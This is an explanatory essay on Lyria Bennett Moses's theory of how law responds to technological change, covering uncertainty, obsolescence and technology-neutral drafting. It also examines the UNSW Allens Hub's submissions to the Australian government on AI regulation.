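# Lyria Bennett Moses and the Allens Hub on Regulating Technological Change

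## Bennett Moses, the Allens Hub and the four legal problems of new technology

Lyria Bennett Moses is a legal scholar at UNSW Sydney who studies what happens to law when technology changes. Since 2003 she has argued that inventions as different as the railway and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) cause the same few kinds of legal problem. She also thinks "technology" is usually the wrong thing for a law to target. Until 2024 she directed the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre that applied these ideas to Australian policy, including in its 2023 advice to the government on artificial intelligence.

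Bennett Moses has law and science degrees from UNSW, a university medal in pure mathematics and two postgraduate law degrees from Columbia University, according to her UNSW staff profile, *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*. She has headed UNSW's School of Law, Society and Criminology since 2024, after a term as the law faculty's associate dean for research, according to UNSW's *Lyria Bennett Moses to lead School of Law Society Criminology* (2024). For the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Featured Fellow* page, she described her work using the question of whether Australia should have an AI Act like Europe's or reform law more broadly, for example by fixing discrimination law so that it covers human, machine and hybrid decisions.

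The Allens Hub was a partnership between UNSW's law faculty and Allens, an international law firm. It ran from 1 November 2017 to 1 June 2024, according to its website. At the launch, Allens said 22 UNSW academics would work with its staff. In its closing notice, the hub reported 50 researchers and 86 submissions to governments, parliamentary committees and law reform projects. Bennett Moses was still director when it closed, and Katharine Kemp, another UNSW legal scholar, was her deputy.

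### The race between law and technology

Lawyers have long complained that law cannot keep pace with invention. In 1970 Justice Windeyer of the High Court of Australia described law as "marching with medicine but in the rear and limping a little". Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, objected that people who talk this way rarely define what keeping up would mean, and that most inventions leave the law little to catch up with. Killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder. The latest Holden, then an Australian make of car, is subject to the same road rules as the last one. The electric can opener, an example she used later, needed no law at all. Even when a real question arises, existing law often answers it. In 2001 a court in Massachusetts readily accepted that people could sign an email by typing their names under it, because earlier cases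 had accepted typed names on telegrams.

When the law does need to catch up, Bennett Moses does not assume that parliament must act. Her 2003 article compares legislation with the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Parliament can choose to do nothing, but a judge has to decide a dispute even when it depends on an unclear rule. In 1955 an English court had to decide when and where a contract is formed if one party accepts by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over a wire. Acceptance by telephone took effect when and where the other party received it, while acceptance by post followed a different rule. Telex was instantaneous, like the telephone, and written, like a letter. The court applied the telephone rule, though Bennett Moses thinks there was a good argument for the postal one. She concedes that such decisions come slowly and one at a time, but they are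 flexible, and she thinks legislators would sometimes do better to leave the matter to the courts.

The contraceptive pill and nuclear power raise quite different legal questions, so it is unclear whether there is anything general to say about technology and law. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared teaching a separate law of cyberspace to teaching "the law of the horse", in which a student could read every case involving a horse and learn little about contract or tort. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, Bennett Moses (2007) accepts his point about individual technologies, since no theory can settle whether or how to regulate a given one. But she thinks a set of problems recurs across technologies, and that lawyers who specialise by industry tend not to notice that railway lawyers faced the same problems long ago.

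Her definition of technology follows from this. The word has many meanings, including applied science, factory organisation and technical knowledge. Without trying to find the correct one, she adopts that of the American philosopher Donald Schön, who in 1967 defined technology as any tool, technique, product or process "by which human capability is extended". This definition suits the study of law because technology limits what people can do and make, and when those limits move, the legal limits on the same activities may no longer make sense. IVF let infertile couples have a genetically related child, gave clinics a new service to offer, and produced embryos outside the body, which lawmakers had never had to classify.

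The definition leaves out changes in custom and belief, although law has to respond to those too. Bennett Moses defends this partly on timing. Legal problems arise for the first users of a technology, well before society has got used to it. An early lawsuit over harm to an embryo, for example, concerned events in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth. Reformers also argue differently in the two cases. People who repealed racially discriminatory laws said those laws had always been wrong, whereas nobody thinks a country needed railway law before it had railways. She admits that a war or an epidemic can change a society as suddenly as an invention can, but sets such cases aside because, she says, they raise a different kind of legal issue.

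### Four kinds of problem

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) gives the fullest account of a classification of legal problems she first set out in a 2005 article on IVF. New technology may create a need for special laws, make existing rules uncertain, make them cover too much or too little, or make them obsolete.

Railways show the need for special laws. In 1891 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that air brakes and automatic couplers would greatly reduce the "fearful death rate" among American railway workers. Yet of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. The railway companies had little reason to install them, because they could defend themselves against an injured worker's claim by arguing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job. In 1893 Congress required the safety equipment and removed that defence for companies that did not comply. Special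 laws can also encourage a technology, as when governments subsidised railways or made health insurers cover IVF. Bennett Moses treats the 1893 statute as a special law in one article and as a correction to an outdated liability rule in another from the same year, so her categories evidently overlap.

Uncertainty arises when people cannot tell how an existing rule applies to something new. Before IVF, leaving adoption aside, a child's mother was necessarily both the woman who gave birth and the woman whose egg the child came from. IVF allowed these to be different women, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" became ambiguous even though its wording had not changed. Sometimes the legal category is still coherent, but the new thing does not fit it. When a divorced Tennessee couple fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife.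 An appeals court ordered joint control, and in 1992 the state's Supreme Court held that embryos were neither persons nor property. A new thing may also fit several categories at once. Railway companies were landowners, carriers and operators of dangerous machines, and the rules for each could conflict.

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive when it omits conduct that its purpose does require it to cover. The stock example in legal philosophy is "no vehicles in the park", which a council might adopt to keep the park quiet and its air clean. If someone invented bubble cars that made no noise, emitted nothing and bounced harmlessly off whatever they hit, the rule would ban them for no good reason. It might not cover loud, dirty hover cars, because they would fly above the park and never drive through it. Judges have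 met the same problem in real cases. American courts would admit a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other things, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals, so printouts failed the test, and in the 1960s many courts altered the rule to admit them.

### Obsolescence

A rule can also become obsolete, and Bennett Moses gives three causes. One is that people stop doing what the rule covers. This is often harmless, as when a contract rule about posted letters gets less use once people write by email. It matters when people switch to something that causes the same harm but falls outside the rule. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, and wrote it for the digital tape in use at the time. Copying then moved to the internet,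 and the Act brought copyright owners nothing for the vast majority of it. Bennett Moses sees no reason to repeal the Act, but Congress would have to pass another law to reach its original goal. She says later in the same article that this sort of obsolescence comes down to under-inclusiveness, so it is doubtful that this is a separate problem.

Another cause is a change in the facts that justified the rule. Before the US Radio Act of 1927, stations interfered with each other, and the only technical solution was to put them on separate frequencies. This justified exclusive rights to frequencies. From the 1940s engineers developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency, the best known being spread spectrum, a method of sending low-power signals over the same band at the same time. Preventing interference was still a sensible aim, but it no longer required giving every station its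 own frequency. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that government should stop allocating spectrum, while others hold that private ownership is still best. Bennett Moses argues only that the main rationale for the regime has weakened and that the regime should be reconsidered.

California's paternity law shows how long such a rule can survive. Under an 1872 provision, the child of a wife living with her husband was "indisputably presumed to be legitimate" unless he was impotent. Bennett Moses cautiously suggests that this was a way to avoid speculation when impotence and living apart were the only obvious signs that a husband was not the father. Litigants were using blood tests in paternity suits from the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow them until 1980. Once a test can identify the father, a distinction between impotent husbands and all others looks arbitrary.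 She adds that a state might still want to stop husbands from disowning children, but it would need a new reason.

Technology can even make a rule work against the people it was meant to protect. Some American states protected cattle drovers by letting farmers recover for damage by stray cattle only if they had first put up a proper fence. Barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large tracts of land, and the statutes no longer kept the range open as legislators had intended.

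The remaining cause is that a rule may become too expensive to enforce. Critics have said this of copyright on the internet, bans on sports drugs that testers cannot detect, and old wiretapping statutes. Bennett Moses reports these arguments in only a couple of sentences and does not test them. Her 2003 article had already shown that high enforcement costs do not point to any one remedy. In response to widespread digital copying, some people wanted stronger legal protection for copyright, and others wanted to replace copyright with a different way of paying authors.

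The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1982 that courts should have the power to set aside obsolete statutes, much as they revise their own precedents. Bennett Moses disagrees, because striking out a rule that nobody uses achieves little and judges are badly placed to weigh enforcement costs. The remaining obsolete rules are those whose justification has failed. She thinks these are rare, and that judges can identify them only where the statute's goal is clear. The power would also not resolve uncertainty or address new conduct that no rule yet covers.

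### Why this is not ordinary bad drafting

These problems can all arise without new technology. Many statutes are vague or clumsy on the day they pass. To explain why technological change deserves separate treatment, Bennett Moses draws on two philosophers who used "open texture" in different senses.

For H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, "open texture" meant the ordinary vagueness of words. "Vehicle" plainly covers a working car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A drafter can fix this by adding a definition that lists what is in and what is out, but that makes the statute longer, and the drafter may decide that the extra certainty is not worth the trouble. Friedrich Waismann, the Austrian philosopher who first used the phrase, meant that no definition, however careful, can rule out every case that would leave a word's meaning open. Everyone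 knows what a finch is, but if one spontaneously exploded, it would be hard to say whether it had been a finch.

Unforeseen technology creates the kind of doubt Waismann described. A lawmaker in 1800 could have defined "mother" at any length and still not have thought to choose between the woman who supplies the egg and the woman who bears the child. Unforeseen technology can also make a rule fit its purpose badly. When a legislature adopts a rule, any mismatch with its purpose is usually deliberate, accepted for the sake of clarity, speed or a political bargain, but bubble cars upset a balance that the rule-maker had already struck. Bennett Moses also distinguishes new technology from plain ignorance, because a legislature can have its staff find out present facts, whereas money spent on predicting inventions is unlikely to be well spent. People can therefore fairly blame lawmakers for responding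 slowly to an invention, but not for failing to predict it.

How far drafters can be excused for not anticipating a new technology depends on the case. Nobody drafting a law in 1800 could have accounted for IVF. The Audio Home Recording Act is harder to excuse, because Congress tied it to the recording technology of the day instead of covering digital copying in general. Bennett Moses accepts that careful wording prevents some later doubt, but argues that it cannot prevent all of it.

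Bennett Moses offers law reformers a procedure. They should first list the new things, activities and relationships that a technology makes possible, along with any old ones it has displaced, and ask whether any of the new ones need banning or restricting. They should then review the existing rules and their purposes, asking whether the reason for each rule depended on earlier circumstances and whether the rule clearly applies to the new conduct. If it applies, they should ask whether that serves its purpose, and if it doesn't, whether it should apply. She admits that doing this rigorously for one technology might take a professional lifetime, though experience will usually narrow the list of rules worth checking. The procedure also helps in judging claims that technology has made a rule outdated, because a politician who says this about a rule that passes every check probably already disliked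 the rule.

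## Why neutral drafting falls short and technology is a poor target

Lawmakers who cannot predict inventions might try to write technology-neutral laws, which avoid wording tied to a particular technology. Bennett Moses thinks such drafting can solve only part of the problem. When she examined the idea in 2007, more than four hundred articles referred to technology-neutral laws, but few discussed what the phrase meant. Ten years later, the Australian consultant Roger Clarke (2017) still introduced technology neutrality as a widely discussed principle of drafting.

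### Two meanings of neutrality

Some people who call for neutrality want fairness between existing technologies, meaning that a law should not treat two technologies differently if the reason for the law applies equally to both. They make this argument most often about telecommunications and electronic signatures. Fairness does not always require neutral wording, however. Bennett Moses thinks a legislature could reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more heavily than unsolicited emails because the two involve different costs, and the law would have to mention faxes to do that.

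Other people hope that a neutrally worded law will stay clear, keep fitting its purpose and not become obsolete as technology changes. This goal is much more ambitious, since the law would have to be fair to technologies that nobody has invented yet.

In Bennett Moses's main example, a legislature requires every vehicle sold to have ABS, a system that stops the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. It wants vehicles to stop quickly in all weather, to prevent accidents and so save lives. But the rule shuts out manufacturers whose cars stop just as quickly with other brakes. The legislature could instead require every vehicle to stop from a given speed, within a given distance, on a road covered by a given depth of water. Any braking system that met this standard would qualify, though the drafter would have to choose the test conditions carefully, because a system that does very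 well in some conditions may do poorly in others. Many people have argued for such performance standards in air pollution law.

But the stopping-distance rule still tests brakes. A car with mediocre brakes might have a radar that warns of hazards early, or it might bounce off obstacles like the bubble cars. Either car could save as many lives as one with excellent brakes and still fail the test. So the legislature might instead require only that a car avoid any harmful collision with a stationary object that comes into view at a given distance. The bouncing car would meet that requirement. Bennett Moses has to turn to the flying cars of *Back to the Future* and the beaming technology of *Star Trek* to find something this rule handles badly.

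The most general version is "All must act so as to preserve human life". No invention will make that obsolete, but it is useless as a rule for car manufacturers. It leaves open how to weigh life against other goals, such as economic efficiency, and a manufacturer is unlikely to design a safer car because of it. Each step away from ABS makes the rule more durable but gives the manufacturer less guidance. Bennett Moses thinks general terms work well for some subjects, such as limits on the accumulation of market power. She advises drafting at the level of the highest goal at which the law still has a practical effect.

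The example is a stronger argument against expecting perfect neutrality than against drafting neutrally. Both intermediate rules are better than the ABS rule, and the second fails only for science-fiction vehicles. The weakness in the stopping-distance rule was realistic, though, because radar warnings are now common in ordinary cars.

Drafters can also reduce later doubt by spelling out what they mean. People write "document" when they mean a preserved communication, or "highway" when they mean a public route, and the shorthand causes trouble once communications and routes take new forms. A definition with an open-ended list of examples helps, but not when an invention splits a category in two, as IVF did with "mother", or when a new thing falls under two sets of rules. To prevent that overlap, a drafter would need to foresee the invention and know every other law in the jurisdiction.

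Sometimes a neutral rule would not have worked when the law was written. Bennett Moses concludes that the US Congress could not have written a radio law in 1927 that was both neutral and effective, because using separate frequencies was still the only way to prevent interference.

### Neutrality as a property of the legal system

Bennett Moses looks to administrative agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date, rather than relying on a single statute to treat technologies fairly over time. A legal system can achieve that fairness even if each of its rules eventually goes out of date, provided that someone can update them.

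In the car example, the legislature could authorise an agency to regulate "the safe design of vehicles". The agency would write the braking rules, and could rewrite them when the bouncing car arrived. Its rules would go out of date just as a legislature's do, but an agency with technical experts can usually change them faster. The statute itself could still go out of date, since an agency with power over vehicles has no power over teleporters. Critics may also object to a legislature delegating so much of its power. Bennett Moses thought American courts were unlikely to strike down a broad delegation, and that objections to its legitimacy were out of place in a modern state.

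This kind of express delegation deals mainly with rules that fit badly or have become obsolete. To address uncertainty, her 2007 article relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. If it was unclear whether an old word covered a new device, the agency could settle the question without years of litigation. She noted that an agency had less freedom when the ambiguity concerned its own jurisdiction, and that no single agency could resolve a conflict over a technology that several agencies regulated.

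In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, within limits that the courts enforce, so Bennett Moses's argument about the car regulations still holds. Her argument about uncertainty is much weaker in the United States, because an agency can now only try to persuade a court that its reading is right. The change matters less for Australia, where the High Court declined to adopt *Chevron* in 2000.

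With more of the work back in the courts, how judges read statutes matters more. Bennett Moses favours purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule in light of what it was meant to achieve. She thinks this is more likely to produce the result lawmakers would have chosen if they had foreseen the invention. Judges have even more freedom with common law rules, since they can decline to extend a precedent to a case its reasons do not fit. But some common law rules become rigid over time, and judges sometimes put a new thing into an old category without thinking through the consequences.

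Genetic testing shows how much can depend on how a statute is interpreted. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Genetic tests let employers reject healthy workers who were likely to become ill later. In 1995 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law said that the Act covered this. The Supreme Court later reasoned from the present tense of "limits" that a merely potential disability did not count. Bennett Moses uses the case as an example of an under-inclusive rule, but it also suggests that a judge who started from the Act's purpose might have found these workers protected. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

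Neither agencies nor judges can be relied on to notice that a new activity needs a law of its own, so Bennett Moses sees a role for law reform bodies. In her 2007 article, she gave them a procedure but took no position on what kind of body should follow it. *Bridging distances in approach* (Bennett Moses, 2013) takes up that question by comparing two traditions. Australia has relied heavily on law reform commissions, including a federal one that has operated since 1975 to review, simplify and modernise the law. European countries have put more weight on technology assessment, in which assessors study a technology's likely benefits and harms and try to influence its designers as well as its regulators, often with the help of citizen juries. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972, but later stopped funding it. Bennett Moses thinks that people working in each tradition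 could learn from the other, and that the two could be combined.

Her institutional argument is plausible but thinly supported, and she says she is only sketching what each institution would do. A system that depends on repair also works only if the institutions have the power, money and will to do it. The end of *Chevron* deference and the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment show that a country can take these away.

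### Special rules for new things

Legislatures often take a simpler approach to an invention and pass a law just for it. Lawyers call such a law sui generis ("of its own kind"). In a 2011 chapter, Bennett Moses asked when such laws are a good idea.

A rule's breadth does not determine whether it is tied to a particular technology. Australia's Privacy Act covers genetic information within the broad categories of health information and sensitive information, while Delaware has separate provisions for it. Yet the Australian Act is based on the assumption that people will learn about inherited risks from genetic tests. If a laboratory found the same risk by studying proteins in the blood, the result would not necessarily count as health information under the Act.

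Sometimes a narrow rule is the only sensible kind. A 1985 New South Wales statute requires beekeepers to use frame hives, a requirement that can't be expressed as a general principle. More often the legislature has a choice, and a narrow rule is attractive because it fits better. Developing a drug and developing a machine tool involve very different costs, timelines and risks of copying, so a single patent law will suit some industries better than others. Many people are also repelled by selling human embryos, which seems a good reason to keep embryos out of ordinary property law.

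Bennett Moses accepts these reasons but warns of four dangers. The first is that a special rule will leave gaps if it replaces a general one. Her evidence comes from the University of California at Irvine, where three doctors were accused of using embryos for fertility treatment and research without the consent of the people the embryos came from. Prosecutors believed they could not charge the doctors with theft, because embryos were not property. The only one of the three still in the United States was convicted of mail fraud over insurance forms. California then made it a crime to take embryos without consent, but the new offence did not cover destroying them without permission or handling them negligently.

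People have had more success where courts have been willing to treat embryos as property. One couple who wanted to move their embryos to another clinic got them back through an old legal action for recovering goods. Still, the Irvine case is evidence of a particular mistake, which was to keep embryos out of property law before anyone had written adequate rules to replace it. A special law that operates alongside the general law need not leave such a gap.

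Special rules also cost more to make and administer. Lawmakers have to spend time on each one and may need to set up an agency to enforce it. If every industry had its own patent law, lawyers would have to learn all of them, and inventors would argue about which one applied, increasingly so as technologies merged. Bennett Moses does not estimate these costs, and she notes that shared wording and shared agencies would reduce them.

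The rule may also date quickly. Her main example is the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Chip designs could be expensive to develop and easy to copy, but they were thought too functional for copyright and usually not inventive enough for a patent. Congress therefore created a new right in "mask works", the layouts used in chips. Many people praised the Act at the time, but it has led to little litigation, and one chip designer said that "nobody's using it, period". This is partly because companies have changed how they design and make chips. In 2000 an Australian review criticised the country's own version as too narrow and too tied to one technology to keep up. By then an international trade agreement required every member of the World Trade Organization to give chips special protection.

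A lack of lawsuits does not prove that a law has failed, since a law that deterred copying would also produce few of them. The designer's remark was specifically about direct copying, which makes deterrence a less likely explanation. Bennett Moses adds that such laws can distort technology as well as go out of date. An industry may stick to the designs that a favourable law protects, or redesign its products wastefully to escape a burdensome one.

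The last danger is political. A broad law tends to spread its burdens and benefits widely, while a narrow one may matter enormously to a single industry. That industry will lobby hard, and may be the only source of the technical information legislators need. The people the law would burden may not yet know that it will affect them. Public anger about one incident can also produce a law that deals with little else, as California's response to Irvine seems to have done. Bennett Moses sees these problems as a reason to be wary of special laws, but not to reject any particular one.

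Bennett Moses prefers to keep the new thing in a broad legal category and add special rules where it needs them. For example, embryos would count as property, so existing laws on theft and damage would apply. Separate rules would ban certain transactions and allow only authorised people to use embryos for treatment or research, or to destroy them. She concedes that property law offers little help when a divorcing couple disagree about what to do with their embryos. Some people may also object to calling an embryo property at all, however strict the rules on its use.

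Where no broad category fits, Bennett Moses suggests describing the features that make the new thing special. If chips deserve protection because they are useful objects that cost a lot to develop but involve little inventiveness, then anything else with those features arguably deserves it too. A law written in those terms could still apply after the chip designs of 1984 became obsolete.

Bennett Moses accepts this advice only up to a point. Following the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, she points out that traffic laws rightly distinguish between pedestrians, cyclists and cars because their sizes and speeds differ. A drafter could avoid the word "bicycle" by reserving cycle lanes for human-propelled vehicles less than three feet wide. That might help with some future vehicle, but the rule would be less clear for everyone in the meantime. It might not even last longer, since an electric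 bicycle with a motor and pedals would immediately raise doubts about what "human-propelled" means.

### From technology to sociotechnical change

By 2013 she had extended her criticism from narrow rules to the use of technology itself as a regulatory target, the thing a law is aimed at and defined by. UNSW lists an article from that year subtitled *Problems with "Technology" as a Regulatory Target*. Its profile page, *Lyria Bennett Moses*, describes her as studying the problems of treating technology "as an object of regulation".

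Bennett Moses's paper on law reform and technology assessment, from the same year, contains much of the reasoning that would support this view. She begins with the difficulty of defining technology. Many writers avoid the problem by listing current topics such as nanotechnology and robotics, but people disagree about whether some of these, especially nanotechnology, are real categories.

She then considers the reasons for regulating, which include concerns that technologies may endanger health or the environment, reduce privacy, offend human dignity or distribute benefits unfairly. A legislature can describe any of these harms without naming a device, and old technology can cause many of them too. Bennett Moses adds that general rules on contracts, property and competition often suffice for new technology. Where they are unclear or inadequate, a small adjustment may be enough, but sometimes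 more is needed because the threat is new in kind or no agency has the power to deal with it.

On this reasoning, a lawmaker should look first at what people have started doing and at how well the law already deals with it. Bennett Moses uses the term sociotechnical change for a change in what people can do and actually do that comes from a technology together with its social uses. Her 2017 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* is called *Regulating in the Face of Sociotechnical Change*. IVF shows why the social uses matter. Scientists first created human embryos outside the body in 1969, but the later court cases arose because clinics were storing embryos for couples who then divorced or wanted to change clinics.

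Technology can still be a useful category. Bennett Moses still uses the term "technology regulation" in the 2013 paper, and says that the legal issues can be identified even when people dispute whether a field such as nanotechnology is real. A loose label may be good enough to tell a law reform commission what to study. It is riskier in a statute, where a person's legal duties may depend on whether a product fits the definition. The traffic example shows that a technology can be the right target even in a statute, if its name is clear and the differences between technologies matter to the rule's purpose.

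Other scholars have applied the idea of sociotechnical change to artificial intelligence. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) criticises approaches that look only at individual AI applications or only at AI's effects on existing areas of law. It argues that policymakers should also study how, when and why AI applications enable patterns of sociotechnical change. But it offers this as a complement to the existing approaches, which is a weaker claim than saying that technology is usually the wrong target.

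## What the hub says about AI-specific law

In 2023 the Australian government published a discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI" and asked the public whether it had defined AI well and which risks existing law did not cover. Bennett Moses and four colleagues replied in July with UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023). They had few complaints about the government's definition, but they objected to using any definition of AI to set the scope of a law, because the harms people associate with AI rarely come from AI alone.

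### Harms that do not need AI

The hub's main example is Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that the Australian government used in the late 2010s to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result didn't match the income the person had reported, the scheme treated the mismatch as a sign of overpayment. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then lived on benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. Programmers wrote these simple arithmetic rules explicitly, and the system learned nothing from data, so a law limited to AI would probably not have covered it.

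Bias can occur even without a computer. Organisations have long used ordinary statistics or stereotypes to justify decisions that hurt some groups more than others. The hub makes the same point about the discussion paper's other concerns. People faked photographs long before deepfakes, and they can write disinformation themselves. A simple program can encourage self-harm by producing a fixed message whenever a user types certain words. The government's definition also left out expert systems, which apply rules written by people, but a badly written one can give false answers just as ChatGPT can.

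The hub concludes from this that a law limited to "AI systems" would be fragile as technology changed and would miss harms that people already suffer. The examples support the second claim better than the first. Robodebt and the expert systems show gaps in coverage, but the hub gives no example of an AI law that has gone out of date. The examples also don't show that AI makes little difference. The hub concedes that AI can speed up the production of disinformation and help to target it. Someone could accept all these examples and still think that AI has made a once-rare harm serious.

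In its last submission, to a Senate committee in May 2024, the UNSW Allens Hub added that a law limited to AI could do damage even where it applied. AI makes errors more likely in some settings and less likely in others. If a hospital had to run expensive tests on an AI system but none on a less accurate manual method, it might keep the manual method, and patients would be worse off. The hub prefers rules that aim to reduce error in critical settings, whatever method people use. The argument is sound, but it depends on the manual method being subject to weaker rules, and in medicine, for example, other laws may already cover that method.

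### Reforming general law

The UNSW Allens Hub thinks the government should ask whether its laws still achieve their aims when people use AI. It thinks many do not, and gives examples from consumer, administrative, privacy and discrimination law. It says a complete list would require a full audit of Australian law, and raises the possibility of a review by a law reform commission.

Australian consumer law bans misleading conduct, but a company can manipulate its customers without misleading them. There is some evidence that insurers in Europe, Britain and the United States set prices partly by how much a customer is willing to pay. A machine learning model can estimate this from how long the customer spends reading the terms and conditions, or which websites they visited beforehand. The insurer can then charge more to people who seem unlikely to switch. The hub pointed out that Australia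 lacked a general ban on unfair trading practices, a law that might deal with this kind of manipulation and would not need to mention AI.

In administrative law, the hub listed eighteen federal statutes and regulations that let officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Therapeutic Goods Act, for instance, treats a program's decision as the decision of the head of the department. Some provisions also deal with whether a program is "functioning correctly". That makes sense for a program that calculates a payment, but a machine learning system may be designed to be right in, say, 95% of cases, so it can meet its specification and still get a particular person's case wrong. The hub wanted the law to require testing, explanations and a way to challenge decisions. These requirements would apply to any system whose output counts as an official's decision, so they could cover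 simple arithmetic as well as AI.

The hub took a similar approach to privacy. It wanted businesses to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way even when they had consent, because few customers can understand what they are agreeing to. It also wanted to end the exemption for small businesses and let people sue directly over breaches.

More specific rules would supplement these general ones. A statute could state a principle, and regulations or official guidance could explain what it means for a particular technology, perhaps by naming an international standard that a company could follow to comply. This closely resembles Bennett Moses's proposal for car safety. A definition of AI does less harm in guidance than in a statute, because guidance is easier to revise. The hub preferred mandatory codes that regulators and other groups helped to design over rules written by companies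 alone. It thought Australia's experience with industry codes on disinformation had been poor.

The hub pointed to Switzerland instead of the European Union as a model. It quoted a position paper available from the Swiss website of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The paper acknowledges that algorithmic systems often give old problems a "new dimension or quality", but it opposes a general AI law and recommends adapting existing laws selectively, with a mix of general and sector-specific standards. The hub's summary calls this "the Swiss approach", although the paper was a proposal, not Swiss law. The paper shows that others had reached the same view as the hub, but it offers no evidence of how well the approach works.

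One weakness of this approach is that it depends on many separate reforms, any of which can stall. In September 2023 the Australian government proposed privacy changes much like those the hub wanted. Nearly three years later, a second round of privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies were still on the government's list of priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government had finished consulting on the framework in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

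### A hiring model under discrimination law

Hiring is a good test of the hub's approach because discrimination law already covers it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company that uses a model trained on its past hiring decisions to choose whom to interview. The model takes sex into account and picks 300 men and 180 women. The company's lawyers worry that this is direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a protected attribute, so the company deletes sex from its data and retrains the model. But the data still includes career breaks, part-time work and other things that correlate with sex, and the retrained model picks 290 men and 190 women.

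A woman's chance of an interview has risen from 60% of a man's to about 66%, which is still a large gap, but the company can no longer see it. Without a record of each applicant's sex, it knows only that the model picked 480 people out of 2,000, or 24%. That figure would be the same if the model had picked 240 men and 240 women.

Under Bennett Moses's 2007 procedure, law reformers first identify what has changed. In hiring, a company can now score thousands of applicants on combinations of traits without knowing which of them matter, and a recruiter no longer reads every application. Reformers then decide whether to ban or restrict the new activity. The hub does not propose a ban on hiring models, so reformers would turn to the existing rules.

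Discrimination law is still needed to give women a fair chance at the job, but legislators wrote it mainly with prejudiced or careless people in mind, and it is unclear how well it applies to the model. The ban on direct discrimination may not apply, because the company has removed sex from the data. Indirect discrimination usually involves a "requirement or condition" that puts one group at a disadvantage, such as a minimum height. In the UNSW Allens Hub's October 2023 submission, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, Bennett Moses and her colleagues pointed out that a complex model does not necessarily set such a requirement. It weighs many traits together, possibly without any single trait deciding the outcome.

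Even if a court found a requirement, the company could argue that it was reasonable because the model was a useful way to filter applications. The hub thinks this defence would often succeed, although it cites no case. A court might instead ask whether the company could have found equally good staff with a smaller gap between men and women. The applicant would still have trouble proving the gap, because the law does not require the company to test its model.

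In the terms of the 2007 article, the law is uncertain and probably under-inclusive. The last step of the procedure is to ask whether the law should apply, and the hub clearly thinks it should. The hub would require companies to test for discriminatory outcomes when they base decisions about people on patterns in data, and would reduce their incentive to delete the information needed for testing. It points to international standards for guidance on how to test, but does not say how large a gap in outcomes should be unlawful, and the procedure cannot settle that either.

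A law on AI hiring systems could impose the same duty to test. But the company could then use ordinary statistics to draw up a points sheet, have a clerk score applications by hand, and possibly end up with much the same 290 men and 190 women. This is why Bennett Moses, in a separate submission to a review of the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, attributed the problem to a form of inference, which people can carry out with pen and paper, rather than to a set of techniques.

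That makes the rule broader but not quite technology-neutral, because Bennett Moses's definition of technology includes predicting a person's performance from statistical patterns. A recruiter who simply distrusts women would have no duty to test but would still be subject to discrimination law. By May 2024 the UNSW Allens Hub was calling for discrimination law to cover human decisions, machine decisions and mixtures of the two. This proposal fits the theory better, but the hub did not explain what testing would mean for a human recruiter.

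### Bans, labels and model cards

The hub accepts technology-specific law when the problem is the technology itself. Australia, for example, objected to certain techniques for cloning people, so it had to define those techniques to ban them. It could not sensibly have banned human clones as such, because identical twins are clones. The hub's other two examples are mass identification of people using biometrics such as face recognition, and weapons that automate the decision to kill.

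None of these exceptions needs a general definition of AI. A law on mass identification can define biometric identification, and a law on weapons can refer to firing without a human decision. The exceptions support narrow laws on particular techniques or uses, but give little support to an AI Act that covers many kinds of system.

Elsewhere in the submission, the hub is less careful. It says governments should ban AI as the main decision-maker where a process would otherwise need "rigorous and nuanced human input" and a mistake could cause serious harm or burden human rights. Its examples are lethal force and formal dispute resolution, the second of which it wants to leave to human judges and juries. But an expert system that decided court cases would be just as objectionable, and the government's definition of AI would not cover it. A rule that a human judge must decide would avoid the problem.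 The hub's criterion is also broad enough that it might be applied to hiring, where the hub does not suggest banning AI.

The hub also wants people to have a right, which they could waive, to know when they are dealing with a machine instead of a human. This fits the theory well, because the harm is mistaking a machine for a person. The rule needs to distinguish machines from people, but not AI from other software, so it would cover a chatbot that follows a fixed script.

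The hub's call for labels on AI-generated content is harder to reconcile with the rest of its argument. It says that creators should label an AI-generated image and not present it as human artwork. Such a label would help buyers who might otherwise mistake a machine's work for a person's. It is poorly suited to stopping viewers from believing a false picture of a real event, because the rule would exclude fakes that people make by hand and include harmless cartoons. The hub had also just called fake photographs an old problem. Someone would also have to decide whether a photograph counts as AI-generated when the photographer has used AI only to remove a lamp post.

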